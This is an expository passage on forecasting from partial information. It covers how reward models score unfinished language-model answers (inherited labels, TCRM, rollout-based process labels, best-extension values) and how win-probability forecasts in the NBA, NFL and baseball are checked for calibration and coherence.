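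One could deal with this by fitting a separate curve for each level of player, but each curve would still give equal forecasts to positions with equal engine scores. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Jesung Park (2026) tested whether such forecasts are good enough. He took 1,661 opening positions that are common on Lichess and that Stockfish rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Lichess players reached them a total of 16.1 million times in October 2025. For each position, he compared White's actual results with those predicted from the players' ratings, the rating gap and the time limit.

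Park tested whether the differences were just noise, as they would be if only the engine's score mattered. He divided the players' accounts at random into two groups and kept only games between accounts in the same group. Among positions from the same opening, he measured how well a position's deviation in one group predicted its deviation in the other. The slope was 0.69, where 0 would mean noise and 1 would mean perfect agreement. Measurement error is enough to explain the shortfall from 1. Deviations from October also predicted those from June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

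The deviation is typically small, with a median of about 0.018 in White's expected score. In 71 positions it was at least 0.05, about the value of a 50-point rating advantage, and in the same direction in both groups. Some of these were sharp gambits, but others were quiet positions without obvious tactics. Players on the disfavoured side also took longer over their move.

It is unclear whether the positions themselves are harder for one side, because players choose their openings and the side that does better may have prepared the line at home. Park's comparison within openings removes only part of this effect. The cause hardly matters for forecasting Lichess games, as long as the same kinds of players keep reaching the same positions. But if a forecaster assigned the positions to players at random, preparation would no longer favour one side, and the adjustments learned from Lichess could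 be wrong.

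## How does a model learn to score an unfinished answer?

The training data for a prefix scorer usually consists of judgments about finished answers: which of two answers people preferred, or whether an answer was correct. A developer therefore has to decide how to use those judgments to train scores for earlier points in the text. That choice determines what a prefix's score means, including whether it is a forecast.

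### What comparisons of finished answers leave open

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is

Loss = −ln σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

where r is the score. If the preferred answer scores 2.3 and the rejected one 1.1, the model gives the actual preference a probability of σ(1.2) = 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. The scorer is often a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. It produces such a number after every token (a word or part of a word), but the loss uses only the number after the last token.

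Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model trained this way may assign arbitrary scores to prefixes. The score of a finished answer can always be written as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The comparisons constrain the total but not how it is divided, so many divisions fit the data equally well. One division gives every prefix a score of zero and adds the whole 2.3 at the last token. A model that learned this division would provide no guidance for steering generation until the answer was finished.

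The theorem concerns what the loss permits, so a real network could still score prefixes sensibly. In a small check, Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising, and compared their choices with the scores of an ordinary reward model. The choices matched the scores in 50%, 43% and 50% of cases when the summaries stopped at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and in 80% of cases for complete summaries. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs at each length, even before ties were removed.

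### Letting prefixes inherit the label

Rashid and colleagues propose fixing this by training directly on prefixes. They cut both answers in a pair after the same number of tokens, give each beginning the label of the answer it came from, and apply the same loss to the two beginnings.

This may look like a mistake, since the better answer can have the worse beginning. But the inherited label is a perfectly good outcome to forecast. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, according to their proof, the scores satisfy

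σ( r(prefix A) − r(prefix B) ) = P(the finished answer from A beats the finished answer from B)

Suppose answers that open with a direct reply beat answers that open with an apology in 80% of the dataset's comparisons between the two. The gap between the two openings' scores would then settle at ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The continuation policy here is whoever wrote the dataset's answers, so the scores may mispredict the results when a different model completes the same openings.

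The equation cannot hold exactly for every set of prefixes, however flexible the model. Suppose prefix A leads to answers of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B to 1, 6 or 8, and C to 3, 5 or 7, and the better answer always wins. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A single score per prefix cannot reproduce this cycle, so the trained scores could only approximate these probabilities.

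Inherited labels helped in one of Rashid and colleagues' tests. They used prefix scores to steer a small language model as it summarised Reddit posts, choosing the top-scoring token at each step, and rated the summaries with a separate reward model. The average rating was 2.06 with inherited labels and 1.57 with an ordinary reward model, with standard errors of about 0.2. In a dialogue task, both methods averaged −0.97.

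### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

An inherited label leads to a forecast about a pair of answers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, instead trains the score of each prefix to forecast the final score of the same answer. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), aims for

r(prefix) = E[ r(finished answer) | prefix ]

Nobody observes the true quality of an answer in this kind of data, so the model's own final score stands in for it. TCRM keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers and adds two penalties, each summed over all the prefixes of an answer:

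Lookahead = Σ ( r(prefix k) − [r(finished answer)] )²

Smoothness = Σ ( r(prefix k) − [r(prefix k + 1)] )²

The square brackets mark numbers that training treats as fixed, for a reason explained below.

The lookahead penalty is the squared error between the model's score for each prefix and the final score of the finished answer. In reinforcement learning, that final score is called a Monte Carlo target. As with the Brier score, the expected squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the mean outcome, so the ideal score for a prefix is the expected final score. Most prefixes occur only once in the data, with one ending, so the network can learn an average only by giving similar prefixes similar scores.

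The smoothness penalty compares each prefix's score with the score of the prefix one token longer. Ideally, a prefix's score equals the average of the possible next scores, which is the martingale property. The last target is the final score, so information about the ending passes backwards one token at a time. Training on the model's own next estimate is called temporal-difference learning, and that estimate is called a bootstrapped target. Bootstrapped targets are usually less noisy than final outcomes, but they include any error in the next estimate. The difference between training on final outcomes and on bootstrapped targets resembles the one between fitted and chained models in cricket, except that TCRM trains a single network on both penalties. In theory the penalties do not conflict, because the true conditional expectation minimises both.

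Treating the target as fixed is called a stop-gradient. Without it, training could shrink the gap between two neighbouring scores by moving either one. Nikulkov shows that the best score for a prefix would then lie halfway between the previous score and the average next score. In the earlier example, the correct forecasts were 0.6 before the step, then 0.8 after a sound step or 0.3 after a slip. Minimising the squared changes without a stop-gradient, with the outcomes held at 1 and 0, gives 0.6 and then 0.7 or 0.45. The forecasts would move only half as far as they should, and anyone who saw 0.7 could predict a further rise.

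Training with the lookahead penalty could pull the final scores towards the earlier ones and make the ranking of finished answers worse. Nikulkov reports that final accuracy fell faster without the stop-gradient, but the published figures, as labelled, show the opposite. At a penalty weight of 1.0, final accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. At 0.01, the weight used in the main experiments, the two versions were practically identical.

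#### Accuracy from half an answer

Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on 90% of a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often the preferred answer had the higher score, first for complete answers and then when the model had read only the first half of each:

| Base model | Complete, ordinary | Complete, TCRM | First half, ordinary | First half, TCRM |
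|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The ordinary models performed close to chance when scoring half an answer, as the theorem allows, although the two largest did somewhat better. TCRM improved all of them with little or no loss of final accuracy. The best result was 88.9%, from a model that started at 60.1%.

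Both penalties contribute. On the Llama model, accuracy from the first half of the answer was 61.1% with smoothness alone at its usual weight, 77.9% with lookahead alone, and 84.7% with both. But heavier penalties can reduce accuracy. Raising the lookahead weight tenfold cut final accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%.

An accuracy of 88.9% also means that the first half of an answer is usually enough to predict which one people preferred, but this depends on the dataset. A Llama model trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons reached only 66.1% from the first half and 72.5% from complete answers. All these figures measure how often a model scores the preferred answer higher, so they don't show whether the scores are calibrated.

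#### Finding wrong steps

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a scorer finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. For this test, Nikulkov trained a TCRM on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers. A step counted as wrong if the score fell by more than a threshold during that step.

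The average F1 was 44.9, the highest among the compared methods that used only outcome labels, but just 1.7 points above the next. A TCRM trained on general preferences scored 23.7, and a much larger process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3. A forecaster is at a disadvantage here because an error that the solver will probably fix should barely lower the forecast. A correct step can also lower the forecast if it shows that the solver has chosen a difficult route.

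#### Are the scores really conditional expectations?

Nikulkov found that, on average, the scores of prefixes were too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, and that both errors shrank as the answer went on. Even perfect forecasts show this pattern when cases are split by outcome, so it is not evidence of a fault. A fair test of bias has to pool the preferred and rejected answers.

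The squared gap between current and final scores also shrank with length, as it should. It did not reach zero just before the end because the score often jumps at the end-of-answer token. Until that token appears, the answer could still continue and get better or worse.

In the last test, however, Nikulkov found a positive correlation between the current score and the remaining change. The two should be uncorrelated if the score is a conditional expectation. Prefixes with high scores tended to end even higher, and prefixes with low scores even lower, so the scores were not extreme enough. Splitting the data by preference should, if anything, lower this correlation, because a preferred answer with a low score must still make most of its gain. The scores are therefore only approximately conditional expectations.

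#### One model for reward and value

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a language model to write answers with higher rewards. It normally uses a reward model to score finished answers and a separate value model to predict the final reward from each prefix. A token gets credit only if the answer does better than predicted. In Nikulkov's runs, a value model that started from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. A TCRM already predicts the final reward, so it can serve as both the reward model and the value model.

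With a single frozen TCRM in both roles, peak memory per processor fell by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and each training step took 19% less time. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers about as high as usual. Nikulkov also trained a model using a variant that adds a small trainable part to the frozen TCRM. A language-model judge preferred this model's answers in 33.7% of cases and those from ordinary PPO in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order in which the answers were presented. The variant saved as much memory as the fully frozen TCRM but did not make training faster.

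These results are weaker evidence of good forecasts than they may seem. With the settings used, the training signal for each token is the final reward minus the value of the prefix before it. An inaccurate value makes that signal noisier but doesn't favour the wrong tokens on average, because the value is the same whichever token the model chooses next. That may also be why a frozen TCRM still worked as the language model changed, even though its forecasts are based on the continuations in its training data.

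### Why ordinary scores can still look sensible

In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view of ordinary reward models. They had a language model answer 50 prompts in up to 128 tokens and scored the text after each 32-token block. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Their scorer is an ordinary reward model trained on preferences between finished answers, although they call it a process reward model.

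This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that prefix scores can be arbitrary, and with the near-chance accuracies Nikulkov measured.

Both scores in the correlation come from the same scorer, and the texts it scores overlap. After three blocks, the partial answer already contains at least three quarters of the final text. If each of four blocks added an independent random amount of similar size to the score, the correlations with the final score would be 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87. The first block's correlation is therefore about what a random walk would give. With 50 answers, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.27 to 0.69.

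Differences between prompts can also raise the correlation. If every answer to a dangerous request gets a low score and every answer to a harmless one gets a high score, partial and final scores will agree across prompts even if the scorer cannot distinguish between two answers to the same prompt. Nikulkov's accuracies come from comparing answers to the same prompt, as a system must also do when it chooses between continuations.

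The two scorers also process prefixes differently. Quamar and colleagues used DeBERTa, a network that processes a whole text at once, so it scores a partial answer as though it were a short complete one. Nikulkov used a language model's outputs from the middle of an answer, at positions where ordinary training never uses them. Scoring a fragment as a complete answer at least gives the scorer the kind of task it was trained for. But the score then reflects the fragment as it stands, and the opening of an excellent answer may be useless by itself.

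### Labels from rollouts

When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, developers can train on success or failure instead of preferences. The easiest method is to label every step of a solution 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this outcome-supervised estimation. A single label is very noisy, but the average label over many solutions is the success probability, so a model trained with log loss on enough solutions would learn to forecast success.

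Completing each prefix several times, with each completion called a rollout, reduces the noise in its label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. Soft labels average to the true success probability, with a sampling error that shrinks with more rollouts. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds, so hard labels tend to overestimate that probability, and training on more prefixes doesn't remove the bias.

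An example from Xie and colleagues shows how the labels diverge. The task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solver correctly finds 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The solver's answer is 484 instead of 40. The rollout counts below are invented, for two models that each complete every prefix eight times:

| Step | Correct? | Strong model: successes | Soft | Hard | Weak model: successes | Soft | Hard |
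|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10101 = 3 × 3367 | yes | 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 3367 = 7 × 481 | yes | 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 481 is prime | no | 3 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| The factors to add are 3 and 481 | no | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| The answer is 484 | no | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The strong model sometimes notices that 481 is not prime, so its hard labels place the first error two steps late. Its soft label falls at the right step, but only to 0.38, which is also the weak model's label for a correct first step. The same label can apply to a correct step scored with a weak model and to an error that a strong model might fix, because it measures how likely the model used for scoring is to finish correctly.

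Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured this effect using the human labels in ProcessBench. They ran eight rollouts from every step with four models and predicted that the error was at the first step from which no rollout succeeded. Predictions that came too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, predictions that came too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

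Larger models do not solve the problem. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements of steps, again using an F1 score. Labels from general-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.55, while labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 0.70.

### Denoising, and what it removes

Both groups treat the dependence on the completing model as noise and try to remove it. Ding and colleagues first estimate how often the model solves the whole problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. They discard problems where self-confidence is low, then divide each remaining soft label by it and cap the result at 1. If the weak model in the example solved the problem from scratch 35% of the time, its labels of 0.38 and 0.50 for the two correct steps would both become 1.

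They also adjust for errors detected too late. They use the rescaled soft label for the two steps before the first step with no successes, and the hard label for earlier steps. For the strong model, with a self-confidence of 0.9, the labels in the example become 1, 1, 0.42, 0.14 and 0. These are much closer to the truth about the steps than the hard labels 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

A process reward model trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding 97,000 samples from two other models raised the score to 59.1. A model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, scored 56.5.

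Xie and colleagues use a language model to read each successful rollout and check whether it explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, they count the rollout as a failure for that step. In the example, this would turn the strong model's three successes after "481 is prime" into failures. They then train a process reward model on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, and train again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds.

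The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original hard labels to 44.3 with corrected labels, and to 57.4 after the repeated training. Accuracy in choosing among eight finished solutions improved less, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, but taking the most common answer gave 75.8%.

These corrections, however, remove some of the information a value estimate needs. The strong model succeeds in three of eight attempts after the false claim about 481, so a forecaster should give about 0.38, and relabelling those successes as failures makes the forecast too low. Dividing by self-confidence makes it too high, because the weak model's label becomes 1 at a point where the model succeeds less than half the time. Revising labels with the model's own predictions doesn't use outcomes, so it could just as well reinforce a shared error. Someone who needs probabilities would do better to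 keep the soft labels, or to correct the trained model's outputs against results afterwards.

A model can also learn both targets. Chen and colleagues train one network with two outputs. One is trained on labels from a larger language model to predict whether the current step is correct, and the other predicts eventual success. In a preliminary test, a model trained on step correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution and a value model was better later on, which suggests why both are useful.

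The combined score used to rank solutions is the sum of the two outputs, with a weight on the second. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 512 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the combined score picked a correct one 63.4% of the time. A model trained only on step correctness did so 58.4% of the time, and one trained on rollout labels 60.4%. On easier grade-school problems, the combined score was only 0.3 points better than step correctness alone. The combined score is not a probability, but the success output can be checked against results separately.

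### Scoring a prefix by its best extension

All the forecasts so far average over the ways an answer might continue. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a system looking for the best answer should instead score a prefix by its best possible ending.

Scoring an unfinished answer by its expected reward can miss the best answer. For example, if prefix A is equally likely to lead to an answer with reward 6 or one with reward −6, and prefix B always leads to an answer with reward 4, their expected rewards are 0 and 4. A scorer based on averages therefore prefers B, although the best answer begins with A.

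A second counterexample concerns inherited labels, which several of the same researchers had proposed a year earlier. Suppose the data contain three comparisons, each between an answer that starts with A and one that starts with B. The best answer overall starts with A and wins its comparison, but two poor answers that also start with A lose theirs. Prefix A therefore wins one comparison in three, so its score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 below B's.

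It would be impossible to search every ending, so Rashid and colleagues impose a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

V(prefix) = max over the next token of V(prefix + token)

Applying the condition repeatedly shows that V(prefix) equals the reward of the best finished answer that starts with that prefix. The condition is also the rule behind Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and differs from the martingale property only in using the maximum instead of the average. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers and a squared penalty for violating the condition. The network scores every possible next token in a single pass, so finding the maximum takes little computation.

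The method achieved an average reward of 2.05 when used to steer summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 1.56 for inherited labels and 1.15 for a scorer based on expected reward. The standard errors were 0.15 to 0.19. It took 5 minutes to write the summaries, while the other two took about half an hour. On dialogue, its lead over inherited labels was within the margin of error. The method is faster because of its single-pass design. It is less clear why its reward is higher, because the comparison changes both the design and the training target.

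The counterexamples depend on the continuation policy. If an ordinary language model finishes the answer without further guidance, prefix A has an expected value of 0, and B is the better choice. A is better only if the system can reliably steer towards the good ending later. Rashid and colleagues reply that a value used to improve a language model should not depend on the model's current behavior. That is reasonable if the guidance works well, but using best-extension scores amounts to assuming that it works perfectly.

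Learned scores make this assumption riskier, because taking the maximum favours the tokens that the model overrates most. If ten next tokens were equally good and each score had an independent error, the highest score would be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the training data contain only one or a few of them after any given prefix. The scores of the rest come from generalisation alone, so they again have some of the freedom that the theorem describes in ordinary reward models.

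In mathematics, the value of the best extension would be a poor guide even if a model could learn it exactly. A solver can nearly always write "that was wrong, let me start again" and go on to the correct answer. If only the final answer counts, almost every prefix has a best extension worth 1, so the score no longer separates promising prefixes from hopeless ones. Hard labels approach the same result as the number of rollouts grows, because even a very unlikely recovery will eventually appear in one of them.

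## How do we check the probabilities at every stage?

A forecaster can be too confident early and not confident enough late, and these errors can cancel when all the forecasts go into one reliability diagram. Suppose a scorer rates the same 200 solutions once near the beginning and once near the end, and happens to use only the values 0.3 and 0.7:

| Stage | Forecast | Prefixes | Successes | Success rate |
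|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Early | 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Late | 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Both together | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |

The pooled forecasts lie exactly on the diagonal, so their ECE is zero, but the ECE at each stage is 0.10. The early forecasts are too extreme and the late ones are not extreme enough. A scorer that ignores how much work remains tends to make these errors, as did Foster and Stine's basketball model, which left out the game clock.

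Pooling also gives long trajectories more weight. A 40-step solution contributes ten times as many points to the diagram as a 4-step one. If long solutions fail more often, the success rate will be lower among prefixes than among solutions.

Checking a single stage avoids the cancellation but leaves the other stages untested. For example, *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (2025) compared start-of-game win probabilities from the US sports network ESPN with the results. The two agreed closely, but this doesn't show how accurate ESPN's forecasts are in the final minutes.

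### Calibration surfaces

*Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) checked ESPN's forecasts throughout 1,213 games from the 2018–19 NBA season. ESPN updates its forecast at each score, foul or change of possession, and a typical game has 460 to 480 such events.

Yeh and colleagues in effect draw a reliability diagram at every moment of the game. They rank the games by their forecasts at that moment and divide them into ten bins of about 121 games each. With bins of equal width, the middle bins would be nearly empty late in the game, when most forecasts are close to 0 or 1. In each bin, they compare the median forecast with the share of home wins and calculate a confidence interval for that share.

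Joining the upper ends of the intervals across forecasts and game times produces one surface, and joining the lower ends produces another. The forecasts pass if the plane where the win rate equals the forecast lies between the two surfaces everywhere. Since a three-dimensional plot is hard to read, Yeh and colleagues also plot how close the plane comes to leaving the gap between the surfaces at each moment.

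The type of interval matters near the end of the game. If all 121 home teams in a bin win, the standard interval has zero width, and a forecast of 0.99 would count as an error. Yeh and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval, which here reaches down to about 94%. They analyse forecasts below 0.005 or above 0.995 separately. ESPN gave the home team more than 0.995 at some point in 555 games, and the home team won 553 of them. ESPN gave the home team less than 0.005 in 343 games, and the home team won one.

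ESPN's forecasts were generally well calibrated at all stages, as was a constant forecast of 0.593, the home teams' win rate in earlier seasons. A regression on the score difference that left out home advantage was poorly calibrated early in the game but well calibrated later. Pooling forecasts from all stages can hide this kind of error.

Passing this check is limited evidence of calibration, because with 121 games in a bin, the interval around a 50% win rate extends about 12 percentage points in each direction. A forecast that was wrong by 10 points at one moment would therefore usually pass.

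#### Is one forecaster better than another?

To find out which of two forecasters is better, Yeh and colleagues compare their Brier scores at each moment. If two forecasters give a and b, and the outcome is Y, the difference in their squared errors is

(a − Y)² − (b − Y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2Y)

The outcome affects the difference in Brier scores only in proportion to a − b, the gap between the two forecasts, so most of the random variation from outcomes cancels when the forecasts are similar. If they typically differ by 0.05, 1,213 games are enough to estimate the difference in scores to within about 0.003.

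One forecaster may be slightly better throughout the game without being significantly better at any single moment. To detect this, Yeh and colleagues square the difference in Brier scores, add it up over the whole game and compare the total with what chance would produce if the two forecasters were equally good. In simulations where a regression left out the teams' relative strength, this test detected the omission 38% of the time with 100 games and 98% of the time with 500.

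ESPN was significantly better than four simple models, including one that used only pre-game strength and one that used only the score difference. But it was not significantly better than a logistic regression that used both and fitted their weights separately for each moment of the game. The regression had a slightly better Brier score until the last moments, although that difference was not significant either.

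The regression was not fully independent of ESPN's model, because it used ESPN's pre-game probability to measure team strength. The comparison therefore tests only what ESPN's model adds during the game, and any information it uses beyond the score and the clock did not detectably improve its predictions.

### How high should a losing team's chances have been?

Forecasts can be calibrated at each stage without being coherent over time. One test of coherence uses the highest win probability reached by the losing team, a statistic sports fans use to describe a collapse.

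On November 5, 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers 85–67 late in the third quarter, and ESPN gave them a 96.9% chance of winning. They lost 118–112. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) point out that the 96.9% should be compared with the highest win probabilities other losing teams reached, because it was the Bulls' highest of the game and the game was chosen because they lost. The loss therefore shouldn't be read as an event that had a 3.1% chance.

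Coherence determines how high those peaks should be. Suppose a team's forecast win probability starts at p₀ and moves without jumps, and we stop watching when it first reaches some level x above p₀, or at the end of the game if it never does. By the optional stopping theorem, a coherent forecast has the same average when we stop as at the start, as long as the decision to stop uses only what has happened so far.

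If the forecast reaches x, its value at the stopping point is x. If it never reaches x, the team must have lost, because a winner's forecast passes through x on its way to 1, and so the value is 0. Therefore

p₀ = x × P(reach x) + 0 × P(never reach x), which gives P(reach x) = p₀ / x

This includes all the games that the team wins, which have probability p₀. Subtracting them leaves the games in which the team reaches x and then loses:

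P(peak ≥ x and loss) = p₀/x − p₀ = p₀(1 − x)/x

Dividing by the probability of a loss, 1 − p₀, gives the result:

P(peak ≥ x | loss) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × [(1 − x) / x]

For an evenly matched team and x = 0.9, this is 1 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so 11% of losing teams should have had a 90% chance of winning at some point. In 1,000 such games, the team reaches 90% in 556 and loses 10% of those, or about 56. These make up 11% of its losses, rather than 10%, because it loses only 500 games in total.

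Either team can reach a win probability of x and still lose, so the probability that this happens in a game is the sum of p₀(1 − x)/x and the same expression for the opponent. The two starting probabilities add to 1, so the sum is (1 − x)/x, as long as neither team started above x. For the Bulls' 96.9%, this gives 3.2%. An NBA season has 1,230 games, so about 39 teams a season should reach at least 96.9% and lose.

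#### What ESPN's forecasts show

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner applied this to ESPN's forecasts for 8,276 NBA games and 1,848 National Football League (NFL) games from the 2018 to 2024 seasons. They converted each losing team's peak win probability into the share of games in which the loser's peak would be lower if the forecasts were coherent. For example, the Bulls' peak becomes 0.968. If the forecasts are coherent, 5% of games should score above 0.95, which usually means the loser's win probability peaked above about 95.2%.

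In the NBA, 6.3% of games did, which is 1.3 percentage points more than the expected 5% (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). There was no clear excess in the top 1%. A test of the whole distribution also rejected coherence, with a largest discrepancy of 9.7 points, so the problem is not confined to the most dramatic collapses. The intervals were computed by resampling teams instead of single games, because games that share a team are not independent. Removing 16 games in which the feed had wrongly given the eventual loser a probability of 1 made almost no difference.

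In the NFL, 4.5% of games were in the top 5%, and the test of the whole distribution found no departure from coherence (p = 0.736). But the NFL sample is less than a quarter of the size.

#### The effect of discrete updates

Real forecasts jump, so fewer losing teams reach high peaks than the formula predicts. A forecast that jumps from 0.85 to 0.95 overshoots 0.9, and the average across paths can equal p₀ only if fewer paths reach 0.9. Some winners also pass x only when the game ends. The formula is therefore an upper limit for forecasts with discrete updates.

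The earlier four-path example shows how loose that limit can be. The forecast started at 0.6, moved to 0.8 or 0.3 after one step, and then went to 1 or 0. For x = 0.7, the formula gives a limit of (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.64. But paths through 0.8 account for only 0.12 of the 0.40 probability of failure, so the true share of failures whose forecast reaches 0.7 is 0.30, even though the forecasts are perfect.

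Discrete updates therefore can't explain the NBA excess, because they would have made it smaller. The NFL's apparently normal result is less reassuring, since infrequent updates can hide an excess. The median NFL game in the sample had 175 updates, compared with 466 for the NBA.

### The first time a forecast reaches 95%

A related test avoids this problem by using the forecast actually published at the crossing. Stop at the first update that gives a team at least 95% while there is still time on the clock. If that update gives 96%, the implied chance of losing is 4%. Under coherence, the average implied chance must equal the share of these teams that lose, however large the jumps are. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner report these results for three thresholds:

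| League | First forecast of at least | Implied losses | Actual losses | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 0.90 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.7 (2.7 to 4.7) |
| NBA | 0.95 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| NBA | 0.99 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| NFL | 0.90 | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| NFL | 0.95 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.9) |
| NFL | 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) |

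NBA teams whose forecast win probability had just reached 95% lost about one and a half times as often as the forecasts implied. The NFL gap at 95% is not significant, but its interval includes the NBA's gap, so the football forecasts may have the same fault.

These results are surprising because the NBA forecasts looked good at fixed times. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also drew calibration surfaces, and found a significant error in only 2 of 196 combinations of time and forecast for the NBA and 8 of 197 for the NFL. Nearly all ten were late in the game, and in each of them the teams had either all won or all lost. These errors may not be real, because the intervals come from resampling the observed games, and resampling games that all ended the same way always gives the same win rate.

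Random errors in the forecasts could explain the contrast. Suppose each forecast is 4 points too high or too low. At a fixed time, forecasts of 0.80 come from a mix of teams with true chances of 0.76 and 0.84, so they can be right on average. But a team whose chances are rising will usually cross 0.80 for the first time on a forecast that is too high. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner do not identify the cause, but they mention the model, the information it uses and the way ESPN publishes its output as possibilities.

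The test matters for any system that acts when a score first passes a threshold, such as one that stops generating solutions once a solution reaches 0.95. The system's error rate depends on how well calibrated scores are when they first pass the threshold, and calibration can be worse at that point than at a fixed step.

### Too much movement, or too little

Under coherence, the squared changes in a forecast add up to p₀(1 − p₀) on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2021, turned this into a test that works between any two moments. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If a forecast moves from p to q, the squared movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

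(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

In a coherent series, q equals p on average, so the right side averages zero. Average movement must therefore equal average uncertainty reduction, and the ratio of the first to the second should be 1. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

The right side also shows which errors the test can find. It is positive on average when forecasts above 0.5 tend to fall and forecasts below 0.5 tend to rise, as happens when a forecaster overreacts to news. It is always zero at p = 0.5, so the test can't detect errors there. The series must again end with the outcome.

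Augenblick and Rabin tested FanGraphs' win probabilities for 11,753 baseball games from 2006 to 2010. The ratio of actual to expected movement was 0.931, so the forecasts moved about 7% too little, a difference far too large to be chance. By contrast, 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events moved their forecasts 20% too much. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, which fell to 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

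They suggest three reasons why a baseball algorithm might fail. The relation between situations and results may have changed since the seasons it learned from, so that a lead that used to win 90% of the time now wins more often. If situations are defined too narrowly, each has few past games, which makes the estimates noisy. If they are defined too broadly, the algorithm can drop information it used a moment earlier. Noise makes the estimates move more, and dropping information usually does too, so a change in the game fits the result best.

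FanGraphs's forecasts may also move too little because they use Tango's tables, which assume average teams. A team that has built a lead is probably better than average, so its forecast would tend to keep rising. Augenblick and Rabin add that an algorithm that makes this assumption can still be well calibrated.

Caprini (2022), in *Analysis of Excess Movement in nflfastR's Win Probability Prediction Streams*, repeated the test on 500 baseball games from 2021, using forecasts from MLB.com. The ratio was 0.994, and Caprini concludes that these forecasts appear to do better than FanGraphs', but the sample is too small to show that. If games start near even odds, its 95% interval for total movement runs from about 8% too little to 6% too much, which includes FanGraphs' shortfall. The public football model nflfastR had a ratio of 0.960, which was also not significantly different from 1.

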